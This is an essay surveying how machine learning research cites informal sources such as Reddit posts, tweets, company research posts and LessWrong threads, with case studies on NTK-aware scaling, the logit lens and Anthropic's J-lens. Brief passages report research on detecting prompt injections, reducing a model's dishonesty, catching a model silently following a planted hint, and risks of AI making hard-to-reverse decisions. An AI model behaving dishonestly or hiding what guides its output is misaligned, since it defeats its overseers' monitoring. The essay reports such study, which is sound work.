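*YaRN* cites the Reddit post by its web address. The contact addresses of the paper's two lead authors, Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", which match the usernames of bloc97 and of a second Reddit user, emozilla, whose post extended the method. The citation therefore mostly shows the authors crediting their own earlier work, which they had published only online, rather than making an independent judgement.

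They also acknowledged the method's faults. The right base was hard to calculate in advance, so users had to find it by trial and error. The new base also pushed some rotations slightly outside the range used in training, so fine-tuned models did worse with it than with position interpolation. YaRN, accepted at ICLR 2024, uses a refined version of the method.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's Qwen language models, provides better evidence that other people trusted the post. It credits bloc97 by account name for "one of the key techniques" for handling longer texts. The Qwen team trained the models on texts of 2,048 tokens, then measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on longer academic papers. The team used emozilla's version, which increases s only as the text gets longer and so leaves short texts unaffected.

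| Length of text in tokens | Qwen-7B, unmodified | Qwen-7B with dynamic NTK-aware scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 4,096 | 39.35 | 3.59 |
| 8,192 | 469.81 | 3.66 |
| 16,384 | 2,645.09 | 5.71 |

The unmodified model was useless at 8,192 tokens, but the modified one predicted text about as well as it did at its original limit. Two further techniques lowered perplexity at 16,384 tokens to 4.32. The Qwen team therefore had its own measurements when it cited the post.

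Papers kept citing the post after YaRN appeared. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023), a survey of ways to handle longer texts, discusses the post's method alongside methods from papers and cites bloc97 for it. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) cites the post by account name and web address more than two years after it was published. *LongRecipe* (2024) cites both the post and YaRN, but lists the post under the names of two published researchers, Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, instead of the pseudonym. The account appears to have been Peng's alone.

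A citation to the paper can also replace one to the post. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), which is in Chinese, explains that the method came from the open-source community and was not originally in a reviewed paper, but it refers readers to YaRN for the details. Its author clearly didn't look down on the method's origins, but a count of references would record one citation for YaRN and none for Reddit.

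### Why a pseudonym did not matter

The simplest explanation for the post's success is that readers could run the code. They could test bloc97's claim by changing one number and running a model that anybody could download. A contributor called cebtenzzre tested it for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and measured a perplexity of 7.03 for the original NTK-aware method, compared with 10.39 for position interpolation. cebtenzzre still thought fine-tuned models were far better, and recommended an existing one that used position interpolation. EleutherAI, a research group that includes one of YaRN's authors, also describes the comparison as mixed, with bloc97's method ahead on longer texts when the model isn't fine-tuned.

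These checks were informal, but they gave readers evidence for the result that bloc97's identity could not provide. A reader who had reproduced the result did not need to know whether bloc97 was a professor or a student.

Timing also helps explain the citations of the Reddit post. The Qwen team released its report in the same month as YaRN, about three months after the post, so it could not have taken the method from a paper while building its models. Someone who wants to credit a new method has to cite whatever exists. Many authors might have preferred a paper if one had been available, and the switch to YaRN in some later work suggests that a few did.

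Position interpolation comes closer to a fair comparison because it has both an informal and a formal source. A pseudonymous blogger, kaiokendev, and a team of researchers led by Shouyuan Chen proposed it at about the same time, the blogger in running notes on a personal site and the researchers in a preprint. Peng and colleagues credit both. The Qwen team, which also cites a Reddit post, credits only the preprint when it compares position interpolation with bloc97's method. A general discount on informal sources would produce this pattern, but the Qwen team may have found the preprint more useful to cite because it also gave a theoretical analysis, and one sentence in one report is weak evidence.

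The post by bloc97 would have lost points on the checklists that reviewers use to grade grey literature, because its author was pseudonymous and probably also because of its outlet. The post was valuable because its claim was easy to test, which readers could not have judged from the outlet.

The Qwen team cited a Reddit post even though Reddit is also a forum, with open registration, pseudonyms and voting. If researchers do discount posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum more than other informal sources, the reason is therefore more likely to be the sites' reputation or the kind of content they publish than the forum format. Some LessWrong posts do present testable methods, such as the logit lens, a way of reading a language model's intermediate predictions.

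bloc97 and Jordan are famous successes, but many other people have posted methods on Reddit and personal blogs that nobody cited, some of which may have been just as good. The two cases show that a post can succeed even though people generally take informal sources less seriously, but not how often this happens.

### "Vibe coding", a cited term

The reliability of a post hardly matters when it is cited for introducing a new term. On 2 February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, used "vibe coding" in a post on X to mean programming by telling an AI what to do and paying little attention to the code it writes. He later called the post "a shower of thoughts throwaway tweet". *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 4.5 million people viewed the post and that Collins English Dictionary made the term its word of the year.

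Researchers still cite the post because the term comes from it, and even a thoroughly reviewed paper would be a worse source for the term's origin.

Michels and colleagues handle such posts more carefully than most authors. Their review of vibe coding cites 123 sources and sorts them into tiers:

- High: peer-reviewed papers, independent research reports, newspapers and magazines, and literature from before 2025.
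- Medium-high: preprints.
- Medium: technology journalism and blogs.
- Low: publications by vendors, and community sources.
- Primary: statements by key figures, which count as good evidence of what the person said but not of whether it is true.

The "primary" tier accounts for sources whose value as evidence depends on the claim, which a single ranking cannot do. Karpathy's post is excellent evidence for the origin of the term "vibe coding" but poor evidence that the practice makes programmers faster. Garousi and colleagues rank outlets on a single scale, which would give a tweet no points for either purpose. Placing newspapers alongside peer-reviewed papers is harder to defend, because a journalist reporting on a technical study may know far less about it than a specialist blogger.

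The review also labels material from blog posts and vendors in the text, and flags any important empirical claim that rests on a single unreviewed source. It cites archived copies of tweets, blog posts and vendor pages in case the originals change or disappear. It uses a different archive for X because the Wayback Machine's copies of posts there show only a JavaScript error notice.

Michels and colleagues take their definition of vibe coding from a blog post rather than from Karpathy's original post. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that someone who reviews, tests and understands all the code an AI produces is not vibe coding. Michels and colleagues found this the most precise way to separate vibe coding from other AI-assisted programming and used it throughout their review. They cited Karpathy's better-known post for the name.

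Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, gave Karpathy's description a more formal role. They reviewed 266 sources, of which 190 were grey literature, and classified each by how directly it dealt with vibe coding. Some authors describe the practice without using the name. The reviewers classed such a source as direct only if it explicitly showed four features:

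1. The developer mainly gives instructions in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes and revises the code.
3. The developer does little or no line-by-line checking.
4. The developer accepts or rejects the code mainly by how it behaves when run.

The last two come from Karpathy's account. Three sources counted as direct on these features alone. Sources that fell short could still stay in the review in a less direct category. Karpathy wrote the post quickly and not for this purpose, but a year and a half later researchers used it to help classify the sources in a literature review.

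### Threads as sources and threads as publicity

Researchers sometimes cite a social media thread as the source of an idea. More often, someone posts a thread to draw attention to a paper, and researchers who see the thread cite the paper.

Liu and colleagues cite two threads from X. They use Cesista's *The Case for Muon* for a mathematical point about how Muon limits the size of its updates. The other thread is a discussion by Jiacheng You about rescaling those updates. They credit both You and the researchers behind an arXiv preprint with noticing a similar issue at about the same time, so the thread received the same kind of credit for an idea as the preprint.

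In a footnote, the paper mentions that someone else had also added weight decay to Muon and links to a code change and an online discussion, but neither is in the reference list. A count of the references would therefore include the threads by Cesista and You but miss the code change and the discussion.

The data on threads as publicity is much better. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied more than 8,000 papers that AI influencers shared on Twitter, now X, between December 2018 and October 2023. They compared these with papers the influencers had not shared, matched on nine characteristics. The shared papers had a median citation count two to three times as high.

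Sharing may not account for all of that gap. Influencers choose papers they find interesting, and other researchers might have found the same papers interesting anyway. Matching can remove only measured differences, and it is hard to measure how exciting a paper looks to an expert. An experiment that chose papers to share at random would show how much of the gap is due to sharing.

Even if sharing accounts for only half of the gap, a fair comparison of blog posts with forum posts would have to account for how many people saw each one. Jordan, Karpathy and several of Muon's other contributors were active on X, where optimizer researchers were already discussing related ideas before the Muon post appeared. Part of the credit their posts received may reflect the size of their audience rather than anything about blogs.

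## Company research posts and technical reports

Anyone could test Muon or bloc97's formula on a downloaded model. Researchers often can't run such tests on the models AI companies sell, which is a major reason papers cite the companies' own web pages. If a company keeps a model's weights and training data private, its own account of the model may be the only one.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that only the companies can see, including logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms behind fine-tuning, and internal test results. An outsider who wants to explain how a company trained its model has to rely on what the company has published.

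Other researchers cite company work heavily. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI research from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for joint work according to each institution's share of authors. The companies' 1,527 items had 119,845 citations, about 78 per item, while the universities' 3,578 items had 78,858, about 22 per item.

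The company figures include research posts that Strauss and colleagues collected from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. They needed these because OpenAlex, the open database that supplied the rest of their data, omits papers on company websites and had none from Anthropic. But the totals combine posts and papers, so a few famous papers could account for most of the gap.

### Announcements, system cards, reports and articles

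A reference that gives only a company's name and a year could point to several kinds of document.

| Kind of document | What it contains | What a paper can reasonably cite it for |
|---|---|---|
| Product announcement | A short description for the public | When a model came out and what the company claimed about it |
| System card | Tests of a model's abilities and risks, and the safeguards the company added | The company's own test results |
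| Technical report | How the company built and evaluated a model, in as much detail as it chooses to give | Methods and benchmark scores |
| Research article | An investigation of a question, with experiments and limitations | Findings and techniques |

These kinds of source overlap. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes a system card, and it is also a preprint because OpenAI put it on arXiv. The report doesn't give the model's size or describe how OpenAI built the training data. A similar report that exists only on a company's website is an informal source.

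System cards are awkward to cite because the company chooses the tests and writes up the results for a product it is about to sell, yet a safety researcher may have no other source for a model's test results. Some cards include results from outside testers, but the company still decides what goes in. Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count of company research, along with product promotions and posts that only duplicated papers, so their citation totals don't show how often researchers rely on system cards.

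Announcements and research articles are easier to tell apart. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is an announcement, so anyone who cites it for a finding is citing a brief summary for general readers. It links to the full article, which has more than 90 figures and a long discussion of its own limitations.

### "OpenAI blog, 1(8):9"

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 report, is probably the best-known technical report that never appeared at a conference, in a journal or on arXiv. OpenAI released it in 2019 as a PDF on its website. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained a language model on millions of web pages and tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

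In one test, GPT-2 answered questions about a document. It scored 55 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples.

The report looks like an ordinary conference paper, but researchers disagree about how to cite it:

- *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) gives "OpenAI Blog, 1:8, 2019".
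- *Predictions For Pre-training Language Models* (2020) gives "OpenAI blog 1, 8 (2019), 9".
- *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023) gives the bare address of the PDF.
- *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) gives only the year.
- *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) gives "OpenAI Technical Report, 2019".
- *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) gives "OpenAI blog, 1(8):9, 2019".

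The last version has the form of a journal reference. Three entries further down, the same survey lists a paper in "Journal of machine learning research, 21(140):1–67", which means volume 21, number 140, pages 1 to 67. OpenAI's blog has no volumes or issues, and the GPT-2 report is 24 pages long, but read the same way, the reference puts the report in volume 1, number 8, on page 9.

Most machine learning authors store their references in BibTeX, a format with a labelled field for each part of a reference. If an entry has the type "article" and lists "OpenAI blog" as the journal, with volume 1, number 8 and page 9, the software prints it like any other journal article, without checking that the journal exists. It is unclear where these numbers came from. A search engine or reference manager may have generated them automatically, and authors may then have copied them.

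The form of the second author's first name suggests that people often copy citations of the report. UMass' *GPT*, a documentation page for a university computing cluster, has both a written reference to "OpenAI blog 1.8 (2019)" and a BibTeX entry that names no journal. The BibTeX entry lists "Jeff" Wu, whereas the report lists "Jeffrey". *Tele-FLM Technical Report*, which also names no journal, uses "Jeff" too, while *Predictions For Pre-training Language Models*, which cites the blog with volume and issue numbers, uses "Jeffrey". At least two ready-made entries seem to be circulating, and authors may describe the report as a blog post simply because they pasted the entry that does.

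Anyone counting references by form could therefore file this one report under journals, blogs or technical reports. Authors who left the word "blog" in their reference lists evidently weren't embarrassed by it. But GPT-2 is a poor test of the general discount, because anyone who used the model had to cite something, and no reviewed paper or preprint existed.

### The Transformer Circuits Thread

The *Transformer Circuits Thread* is the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes research on how neural networks work internally. The team wrote on the site's home page that it would previously have submitted this work to Distill. Because Distill was on hiatus, the team made its own website, as David Ha had done for *World Models*. The first article appeared in December 2021, less than six months after Distill's editors announced the hiatus.

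The Thread adopted much of Distill's format, including interactive diagrams and a suggested citation at the end of each major article, but not its formal peer review.

One of its main articles of 2026 is by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for listing the words a model is ready to use at a given point in its processing, whether or not it goes on to write them. A model passes a vector h for each token through a series of layers. For each layer, the method measures how a small change to h would alter the vectors in the final layer, for that token and all later ones. It averages the effect over 1,000 prompts:

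J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as a refinement of the logit lens, which first appeared in a LessWrong post. They multiply an activation from an intermediate layer by a matrix to estimate what the activation would contribute to the final layer. The model's own output step then turns this estimate into a ranked list of tokens. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in successively later layers.

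The article's suggested BibTeX entry has the type "article" and gives "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal, with no volume, issue or DOI. Authors who paste it get something close to a journal reference. Goodfire, another company that does interpretability research, uses this form in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, with the Thread's name in place of a journal's.

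The Thread also publishes much less substantial work under the same name. By mid-2025, 12 of the 35 items on its home page were "Circuits Updates", which are collections of small results. In the May 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". A reference that gives only the Thread's name doesn't show which kind of work is being cited, much as references to Distill didn't show whether an article was reviewed or invited.

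No outside editor decides what appears on the Thread, but people read the major articles before publication. Gurnee and colleagues thank three people for help with reviewing and 23 others for comments on earlier versions, among them the philosopher David Chalmers.

Two of the 23, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, also wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), which cites the article as "Gurnee et al.", just as it would cite a paper. They describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research. Anthropic's report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions, and they italicized the passages about findings that arrived after their first draft.

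This is more attention than most conference papers get from their reviewers. But Gurnee and colleagues chose whom to ask, and neither neuroscientist could have rejected the article.

In a forum comment, Olah explained that Anthropic decides case by case whether to release research, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases go through a formal review. Because this procedure isn't designed to check accuracy, it could hold back a correct article or release a mistaken one.

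Some Thread articles are also on arXiv, including *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which is about how small networks store more concepts than they have neurons. The first page of the arXiv version of *Toy Models of Superposition* includes a recommendation to read the web version instead. Authors can cite either version of these articles, so a count of references to the Thread will miss some citations.

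### Connectionism

Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, runs a research blog called Connectionism. It looks more like a blog than the Thread does, but its suggested references look even more like those of a journal, with "Thinking Machines Lab: Connectionism" in the journal field and a DOI.

The first post, Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), is about why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely next token. It attributes the differences to servers processing many users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Occasionally this changes a token, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

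He sent the same prompt to one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After He rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. The company released He's code, and anyone with enough computing power could download and run the model, so readers could check the central claim as directly as they could check bloc97's.

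### Citations of industry-funded papers

If a company's involvement makes researchers trust a paper more, it might also make them trust a post more. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) studied 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They took their data from Scopus, a commercial publication database, and sorted the papers by the funders the authors acknowledged.

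| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Only from public or non-profit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The medians show a clear difference, but some of the study's other figures are misleading. Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, by its number of papers. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with other funding needed 893. The index also grows more slowly than the number of papers, which biases the percentages upwards for smaller groups.

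Funding type accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations, not 13.3% as Gnewuch and colleagues write. The correlation was 0.133, and the share of variation is its square.

The evidence that company-funded papers are insular, meaning that they tend to cite each other, is fairly weak. They cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but the tendency to cite their own group was even stronger among papers with public funding and papers with no funding.

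The study provides little evidence about posts because it includes only papers that had passed conference review. It also measures funding rather than employment, so a team of Google employees who thanked no funder would probably count as unfunded, while a university group with a Google grant would count as company-funded.

At most, the medians suggest that company funding doesn't deter readers. They don't show that a company's name attracts readers, since companies may fund research groups that are already strong and topics that are already popular. Companies also fund widely used tools such as PyTorch, and people who use these tools cite the papers that introduced them.

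The share of company-funded papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies may be moving from conferences to arXiv and their own websites. A fall of two percentage points over two years is weak evidence of a trend, but if companies are moving, studies of conference papers will cover less and less of what they publish.

### Unreviewed and self-interested

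Critics of company posts complain that nobody independent has reviewed them and that the company gains if readers believe them.

An academic at Bucknell University who blogs as brk009 (2026) complains that companies never intended many of their technical reports for a reviewed venue, and considers this a different problem from slow review. In what brk009 calls "citation laundering", one unreviewed paper cites a report's claim, others cite that paper, and eventually introductions present the claim as settled although no outsider has tested it.

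Strauss and colleagues make the second complaint, arguing that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down the risks of their products. Only 4% of the company papers they examined dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or misinformation. But the figure for universities was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the main reason these topics are neglected.

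Defenders can reply that a company's reputation, the code it releases and outside attempts at replication keep it honest. For example, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the results in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Anthropic published their comments below the article. Two of these organisations compete with Anthropic. The DeepMind researcher also found a type of solution that the original authors had missed.

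Outsiders can also catch plain mistakes. OpenAI originally stated that the smallest GPT-2 model had 117 million parameters. It had 124 million, which anyone could check once the weights were public, and OpenAI later admitted the error.

These checks work much less well on private models. brk009 accepts that public replication can be faster than formal review, and sometimes more effective, but only when outsiders have the code and standard tests. Replication works poorly when a claim depends on proprietary data or undisclosed training details.

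Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, the method in the article by Gurnee and colleagues, along with the prompts from the experiments. A public website also hosts a version for open models, so anyone can try the method.

One of the article's most striking results comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights are private. The team trained the model to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted it, using tasks from Anthropic's own production training. On one test without interruptions, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the team suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had added, the score rose to 0.22. Outsiders could try something similar on an open model, but they cannot repeat this experiment.

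When outsiders can't replicate a company's results, readers have to rely on the company's reputation. Reputation gives the least assurance about these results, because the company risks it only if someone might discover a mistake.

### When the same staff post on a forum

If Anthropic's researchers published the same findings on the Alignment Forum instead, the complaint about self-interest would apply about equally, because they would still have the same employer. Any released code would be just as useful.

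The complaint about review might be somewhat stronger. A quick forum post is unlikely to have had 23 named readers, although its authors could ask that many. But Anthropic invited the outside comments on *Toy Models of Superposition*, while critics can comment on any Alignment Forum post without an invitation because it also appears on LessWrong.

The biggest difference between a Thread article and a forum post is probably whose reputation is at risk. Anthropic stakes its name on a Thread article, while a forum post mostly puts its author's reputation at risk. This is a fair reason to trust an unknown employee's post less than an official article, but a much weaker reason to distrust a post by someone like Olah, whose name may matter to interpretability researchers as much as Anthropic's.

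One follow-up to *Toy Models of Superposition* did appear on the forum. Nicholas Schiefer, an Anthropic employee who co-wrote the original article, wrote *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* with two researchers from outside the company. They published it on both the Alignment Forum and arXiv, and the Thread links to the two versions side by side. Anthropic was willing to send its readers to a forum post, but anyone who preferred to cite a paper could use the arXiv version.

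## Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Most forum posts are not published under a company's name and have no arXiv version. Readers check them by voting and commenting, and occasionally someone repeats the work and posts the results. The author can respond by editing the post.

Votes are the weakest of these checks because they come without reasons. A reader may upvote a post because it is correct, enjoyable, or took a lot of work. Votes also depend on the subject. More than 60 later posts and comments link to *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 post in which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. The highest-scoring of these, with 337 points, argues against most of the reasons people give for doing interpretability research. A technical post that applies the logit lens has 71. The gap probably reflects what forum readers like to discuss, and neither score measures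 whether the post is right.

A comment on a post is like a reviewer's report in that it can raise an objection the author has to think about. But conference reviewers must judge the whole paper, while a commenter may address a single plot. Authors are also free not to reply to a comment, whereas they can't ignore reviews because acceptance depends on them. However, a post stays open to comments for years from anyone who knows the subject. LessWrong also holds a yearly review, in which users reassess older posts.

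### How the logit lens works

In the largest version of GPT-2, a vector of 1,600 numbers represents each token, and 48 layers change this vector one after another. Each layer l adds something to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation, or LN) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

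nostalgebraist applied this last step to the vectors from earlier layers as well:

logits = W_U · LN(hₗ)

The result is what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing. (The original post left out a learned rescaling that is part of GPT-2's normalisation, but later descriptions usually include it.)

The post tried this on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the intermediate layers predicted "million" and later layers predicted a comma, but the correct word was "billion". After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", but the final guess completed "autoregressive". Guesses from the middle of the network were often sensible and close to the final answer, but not always. When a sentence about the word "plasma" was repeated, the model predicted "plasma" only in its very last layers.

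nostalgebraist also suggested why the trick works. Each layer only adds to the vector, and training tends to favour many small changes over a few large ones, so the numbers keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer. The post warns that the lens shows only some of the information in a layer, and it links to a notebook that lets readers run the method themselves.

### What two commenters changed

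The post originally argued that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately. As evidence, it compared each layer's predictions with the final ones using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence fell sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly.

A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, because its value depends on which distribution comes first. The plots therefore could not show the model travelling along a path from input to output. Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. nostalgebraist did this and added the results to the post. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller, and some unusual words, including "plasma", stayed recognisable for much longer.

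A good conference reviewer might have made the same objection and asked for the same plot. An author who revises a paper before publication can remove the weaker argument, but nostalgebraist left it in place and corrected it in an addendum. This is more transparent, though a reader who stops halfway will see only the version that nostalgebraist no longer fully accepts.

### How the Tuned Lens paper used the post

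Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) wrote the best-known follow-up to the logit lens, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They credit nostalgebraist, by pseudonym, with introducing the method and devote a section to it. They also credit nostalgebraist with discovering in 2021 that it fails on GPT-Neo, a family of models similar to GPT-3, and with a partial fix that keeps the model's last layer in the calculation.

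Belrose and colleagues also found that on two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. They found the lens to be biased, meaning that, averaged over a large amount of text, it gave some tokens much more or less probability than the model's final layer did. For most layers of a GPT-Neo model, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and a model about 75 times as large differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

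Their correction, the tuned lens, transforms the vector before the final step:

logits = W_U · LN(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ translate layer l's coordinates into those of the last layer. Researchers train them separately for each layer to make the lens's predictions match the model's final ones. This translation removed most of the bias and gave better predictions on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model), often with near-perfect accuracy.

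Belrose and colleagues treated the post as researchers normally treat a useful but flawed paper. They named it, tested it, listed its faults and improved on it. Its observations about GPT-2 mostly held up, but they did not apply to similar models as hoped. Belrose and colleagues were probably more familiar with the forum than most machine learning researchers, since they keep their code under an account called AlignmentResearch. However, they also list several earlier uses of the logit lens by other researchers, including one by Millidge and Black that was itself a forum post.

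### The logit lens in later research

By 2026 the logit lens had become a standard baseline for new methods. Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct a fault in it. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, which makes its output from early layers unreadable.

| Lens | What goes into the final step | Where the added part comes from |
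|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | hₗ | Nothing is added |
| Extended logit lens (2021) | hₗ + F(hₗ), where F is the last layer | The model itself |
| Tuned lens (2023) | Aₗhₗ + bₗ | Training to match the model's final predictions |
| J-lens (2026) | Jₗhₗ | Average effects measured over 1,000 prompts |

Other researchers have tested the logit lens alongside newer methods or shown that it is a special case of a more general one. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) has "Logit-Lens" in its full title, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, introduces the logit lens as the simplest way to inspect an intermediate layer. Some of the posts that link to the original post present research that was also released as papers, such as *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (October 2025) and *AuditBench* (March 2026).

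Authors can now also cite the post just to say where the term came from, as they can cite Karpathy's post on X for "vibe coding". But the term is so familiar that the post can lose citations, because authors may stop crediting a method that they expect every reader to know.

### A failed replication of the J-lens

Anthropic announced the J-lens on 6 July 2026. A commenter on LessWrong soon objected that the announcement oversold the method by not mentioning the logit lens, although the full article mentioned it. Others ran their own tests.

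One LessWrong user, a self-described beginner working on an Intel Mac, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The user fitted the J-lens on 30 text sequences, then used 60 other prompts to test how highly each lens ranked the token that the model finally chose. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium model. The post describes the remaining layer as a tiny win for the J-lens, but gives its rank as 221 and the logit lens's as 220. A lower rank is better, so either the numbers are swapped or the J-lens did worse there too, an error that a careful reviewer would probably have caught.

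Using 30 sequences instead of Anthropic's 1,000 prompts does not matter much to the result. When the user repeated the fit with 150 sequences, the J-lens still did worse at every layer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also points out that ten prompts did almost as well as 1,000 in Anthropic's own tests.

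A better objection is that the main test favoured the logit lens. Nanda explains that the J-lens is meant to find words that the model might use later, not just the next one. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it may already have retrieved "basketball", even though that is unlikely to be the next word. The user had anticipated this and also tested predictions up to five tokens ahead, and the J-lens did worse there too. But Anthropic was mostly interested in concepts that a model uses in its reasoning but may never write down, and neither test measured those.

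The logit lens is also unusually hard to beat on GPT-2, because it already works reasonably well there, as Belrose and colleagues had found. Testing the J-lens on newer and larger models does not require a data centre. *JLence*, an independent reproduction, ran it on a Mac with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

The result also depended on how the user fitted the lens. Ignoring the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. It was still well behind the logit lens, but since one setting made a twentyfold difference, others might matter too. In a separate post, another LessWrong user found that the J-lens also trailed on GPT-2 medium, then partly closed the gap by mixing in some of the logit lens. At one layer, the mixture did slightly better than the logit lens alone.

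The failure on GPT-2 therefore looks real, but it says little about the much larger Claude models that Anthropic studied.

The user was careful in other ways. When a commenter called phoenix suggested that the J-lens partly reflects how common each word is, the user confirmed the effect, corrected for it in both lenses, and found that the J-lens still lost at every layer. In another test, the user kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens matrix, and the J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. However, it was producing the same few tokens for every prompt, mostly ones such as commas and spaces, so the user reported the result as a flaw in the test rather than a success.

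Conference reviewers would probably have asked for larger models and a fairer test, or might have rejected the work. That would have kept a misleading headline out of the literature, but it could also have excluded a useful negative result. Forum readers saw both and had to judge for themselves.

Nanda's review is much closer to a formal report. Anthropic asked for it, supplied a draft in advance, and published it with the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Nanda separates four claims in the article and says how convincing each one is. Nanda and two junior researchers also repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The main claims held up, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate. Nanda thought mistakes in the replication or the use of a weaker model could explain this. Conference reviewers rarely do this much experimental work, but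 they can recommend rejection, and the authors don't choose them.

A commenter on Nanda's review tested whether the J-lens could detect when a model was silently following a planted hint. The J-lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript. The commenter had decided in advance to require a larger lead. Nanda had called the J-lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and the commenter thought the result supported that view.

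### Posts cited for an argument

Belrose and colleagues also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky for an argument about beliefs. They date the source to 2007, and the argument is that of Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which first appeared on a blog and is now on LessWrong. The essay's point is that nobody should be able to predict which way their own beliefs will move. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and possible evidence E:

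P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 60% chance and has an even chance of seeing evidence that would raise this to 80%. Then not seeing the evidence must lower the figure to 40%, so that the average stays at 60%.

nostalgebraist had described the logit lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each layer. Belrose and colleagues use Yudkowsky's argument to object to this. Since the lens's bias is predictable, its successive outputs can't be the beliefs of a rational agent taking in new evidence, and anyone who knew the bias could make money by betting against them.

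This citation requires little trust because the equation is ordinary probability theory that a reader can check by hand. The paper also cites academic work on the same point going back to 1926, so it could have dropped the Yudkowsky citation without weakening the argument. For the logit lens, however, it had no other original source to cite.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) cites Paul Christiano's 2019 Alignment Forum post, *What failure looks like*, to support the warning that AI systems could make decisions that people find difficult to understand or reverse. Readers can't check this claim by running code or deriving it from an equation, so Christiano's reputation as a researcher may count for more. Kirchner and colleagues were studying alignment research, so their citation doesn't show how a sceptical outsider would treat the post.

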